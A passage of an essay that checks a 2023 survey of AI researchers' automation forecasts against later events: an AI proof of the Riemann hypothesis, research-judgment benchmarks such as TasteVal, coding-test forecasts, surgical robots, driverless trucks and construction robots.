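The same calculation gives 9% for publishable theorems. Events with a 7% chance sometimes happen, and the two tasks are so similar that both results together are only slightly more surprising than one alone.

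But other forecasters made the same mistake much later, with far more evidence. Mowshowitz points out that in July 2026 the forecasts on Metaculus still put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s, and just before the announcement they put it in 2035. Many forecasters don't keep their numbers up to date, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier. Williams reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Superforecasters gave a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved before the end of the year.

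People who knew mathematics or forecasting better than ESPAI's respondents, and who had seen three more years of progress, also expected the hardest problems to remain unsolved. ESPAI's respondents were therefore not unusually pessimistic.

### What AI now does in AI research

AI is harder to score on an AI researcher's job than on proving a theorem, because the job has several parts and AI is much better at some than at others. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) divides good research judgment into picking interesting problems, designing experiments and interpreting the results, and tests the last two.

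In the test, a model receives one of eight open-ended problems of the kind that leading AI companies work on. The model decides which experiment to run, a separate coding agent runs it and reports the results, and the model decides what to try next. Every model uses the same coding agent, so a model can't do better by writing better code. Each run ends after 40 hours of computing on an H100, a powerful AI chip, or 120 hours of elapsed time.

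Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt on each. Efficiency was measured by how much computing a model needs to reach the expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, and cost about a thirtieth as much per run. At the bottom of that interval, the model would be only slightly better than the experts. The best of a few recruits is also easier to beat than the best researcher in the field.

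The models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But their final scores have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Both trends can be real if each further improvement on a problem takes more computing than the last. For example, if a score rises by ten points each time the computing doubles, a model that is twice as efficient finishes only ten points ahead, and one that is four times as efficient finishes twenty points ahead. The three-month figure describes savings in computing rather than the speed at which AI is taking over the job.

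Models do much worse at choosing what to work on, which TasteVal does not test. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced AI safety researchers to score research proposals that an AI model had written. After the researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals for which people felt sure which was better. They estimate that another human researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

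With only 92 pairs, a score of 60% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The benchmark also measures agreement with people's preferences, and some of the proposals they rejected might have worked out well. Still, both tests' results fit the argument that AI learns fastest where there is a clear score, which a TasteVal experiment has and a research proposal does not.

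AI has also begun to write whole papers. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers written entirely by its AI Scientist system to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. One scored high enough to be accepted, but Sakana withdrew it, as agreed with the organizers beforehand. Workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the main conference, and Sakana's staff had chosen the three from a larger set. The result falls short of the survey's standard, but it came seventeen years before the forecast date of 2042, and the models have improved a great deal since.

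### What people still do at the AI companies

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published about two weeks before the TasteVal results, describes the same model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". In its internal measures, the company also found no sustained doubling of the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

Anthropic reports that outside testing was consistent with this. METR (2026) had access to the model for ten business days and gave it five tasks, including a version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR calls its evaluation preliminary, and Anthropic was able to review and edit the summary. Anthropic has reasons both to overstate and to understate the model's abilities, since a powerful model attracts customers but would also call for stricter safeguards.

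It may seem odd that a model can outperform experts at designing experiments without doubling the pace of research. The explanation may be that the rest of the work sets the limit. If AI makes a fraction f of the work s times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s).

If AI made 60% of researchers' work five times as fast, the whole job would go only about 1.9 times as fast, because the other 40% would take as long as before. Even if AI did its 60% instantly, the job would go only 2.5 times as fast. The numbers are invented, but AI could similarly become very good at most of a researcher's work while companies still needed their researchers.

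This shows on a small scale how the last part of the work can take most of the time. It doesn't support a date in the next century, because the calculation includes no estimate of how long it will be before the remaining 40% can be automated.

### How far LEAP missed on a programming test

Most survey forecasts can't be checked yet, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports one that proved wrong almost immediately. Between November 20 and December 20, 2025, members of the LEAP panel predicted the best score any AI would achieve on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems.

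The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, almost five years earlier than expected.

The error is smaller than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. According to a comment below the post, each of the top four models had solved one problem at the time of the survey, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A forecast of 14% is about two problems, so the experts were off by about three. Between them, the four earlier models had solved three different problems, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no AI had solved before.

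The direction of the error is more informative than its size, because the Institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated AI's progress on three other tests, of mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. But a quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious, and expected a score of at least 60% by 2030.

### What surgical robots can do without a surgeon

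In surgery, machines are much further from doing the whole job. In 2022, the year before the survey, Hamed Saeidi, Axel Krieger and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described a robot that sewed together two ends of the small intestine in live pigs. The robot proposed plans for the stitches, a person chose one, and the robot carried it out. Its stitches were more consistent than those of expert surgeons. The researchers followed the pigs for a week afterwards.

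In July 2025, Ji Woong Kim, Krieger and colleagues reported a robot that needed less help. It had learned from recordings of people operating on pig gallbladders and short written descriptions of each step. The researchers tested it on eight other gallbladders from dead pigs. In all eight, it completed the 17 steps of one stage of the operation, clipping and cutting the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the body. It corrected its own mistakes but was slower than a surgeon.

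Eight successes in eight operations is too small a sample to show that the robot's failure rate is low enough for patients. A robot that failed 31% of the time would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. Showing that the failure rate is below 1% would take about 300 operations in a row without a failure.

The experiment also left out much of what makes the operation hard. A dead pig's organs don't bleed or move with breathing. In a living patient, the surgeon first has to find the duct and artery, which fat or inflamed tissue may hide, and afterwards has to separate the gallbladder from the liver. The surgeon may have to switch to open surgery if something goes wrong.

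Robots already do some surgical cutting. The TSolution One system, which US regulators cleared for knee replacements in 2019, shapes the bone by itself, following a plan the surgeon made from a scan. The surgeon exposes the joint, watches the robot and fits the implant. Bone is much easier for a robot to cut than soft tissue because it keeps its shape and can be held still.

All of this is consistent with the respondents' date for surgeons, which is after 2053, but doesn't confirm it. A robot that could do one stage of an operation on dead tissue in 2025 might need another ten years or another forty to do the whole job.

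### Trucks and house wiring

Truck driving is the physical job in which machines have come furthest. In May 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston in trucks with nobody behind the wheel. A few weeks later it put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck manufacturer's request, but the software kept driving.

Driving on a Texas highway is only part of a truck driver's job. Drivers also work in snow and on narrow city streets, check that the load is secure, back into awkward loading docks and deal with breakdowns. The 2023 forecast of about 2035 therefore still looks reasonable. The 2016 forecast of 2027 now looks somewhat early, since machines would have to learn the rest of the job within about a year.

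The machines that come closest to wiring a house do single steps of the work. Hilti's Jaibot, a construction robot introduced in 2020, reads a digital building plan and drills holes in ceilings for electricians and other installers. A worker has to bring it to the right area and supervise it. Wiring a house also involves pulling cable through walls, making connections in cramped spaces and testing the circuits. Respondents' date for robots doing all of this is 2040, about fourteen years away.

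### Whether the late dates were wrong

The late dates predicted for individual intellectual tasks were clearly wrong. AI solved a problem from the survey's list 24 years early, and it has met most of the standard for publishable theorems. The ranking was wrong too, because respondents had placed these two tasks last.

Compared with other work, physical work now looks further from automation than it did in 2023. Respondents then expected AI to wire a house five years before it could routinely prove publishable theorems, but the theorems have come first. This happened because AI reached the mathematics milestone earlier than expected. Robots could still wire a house before the forecast date of 2040, and they may well do so if AI also speeds up robotics research.

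The early successes came on tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as proofs written in Lean and programs that come with tests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Williams is less sure that the ability extends far beyond mathematics and coding, and imagines AI that can solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggles to plan a wedding. On either view, respondents seem to have judged difficulty by how hard the work is for people and given too little weight to how easily a machine can practice it.

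Respondents most often named a job in computing or mathematics as one of the last to be automated, but several of the tasks in those fields that looked hardest have turned out to be among the easier ones for AI. This weakens one reason for the late date they gave for full automation of labor (FAOL). If respondents were wrong about which work is hardest, their estimates of when that work will be automated are less reliable too.

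The jobs themselves may not go early, because the Riemann proof shows that much work can remain after AI has done the task that looks hardest. Torres reports that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code. Mathematicians now have to work out why the proof is true, simplify it and find other uses for its ideas. AI may soon help with all of this, and readers using AI models found problems in a rival 940-page human proof within hours. But no automated checker can certify that an explanation is clear or that a question is worth asking.

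The same applies to the two jobs respondents put last. A robot that clips an artery perfectly does only part of a surgeon's job, which also includes deciding whether to operate. Similarly, researchers have to choose the problem, even if a model can design excellent experiments. The survey's definition of a fully automatable occupation includes these decisions. They are the hardest parts of the jobs to test, so there is the least evidence of how well AI can do them.
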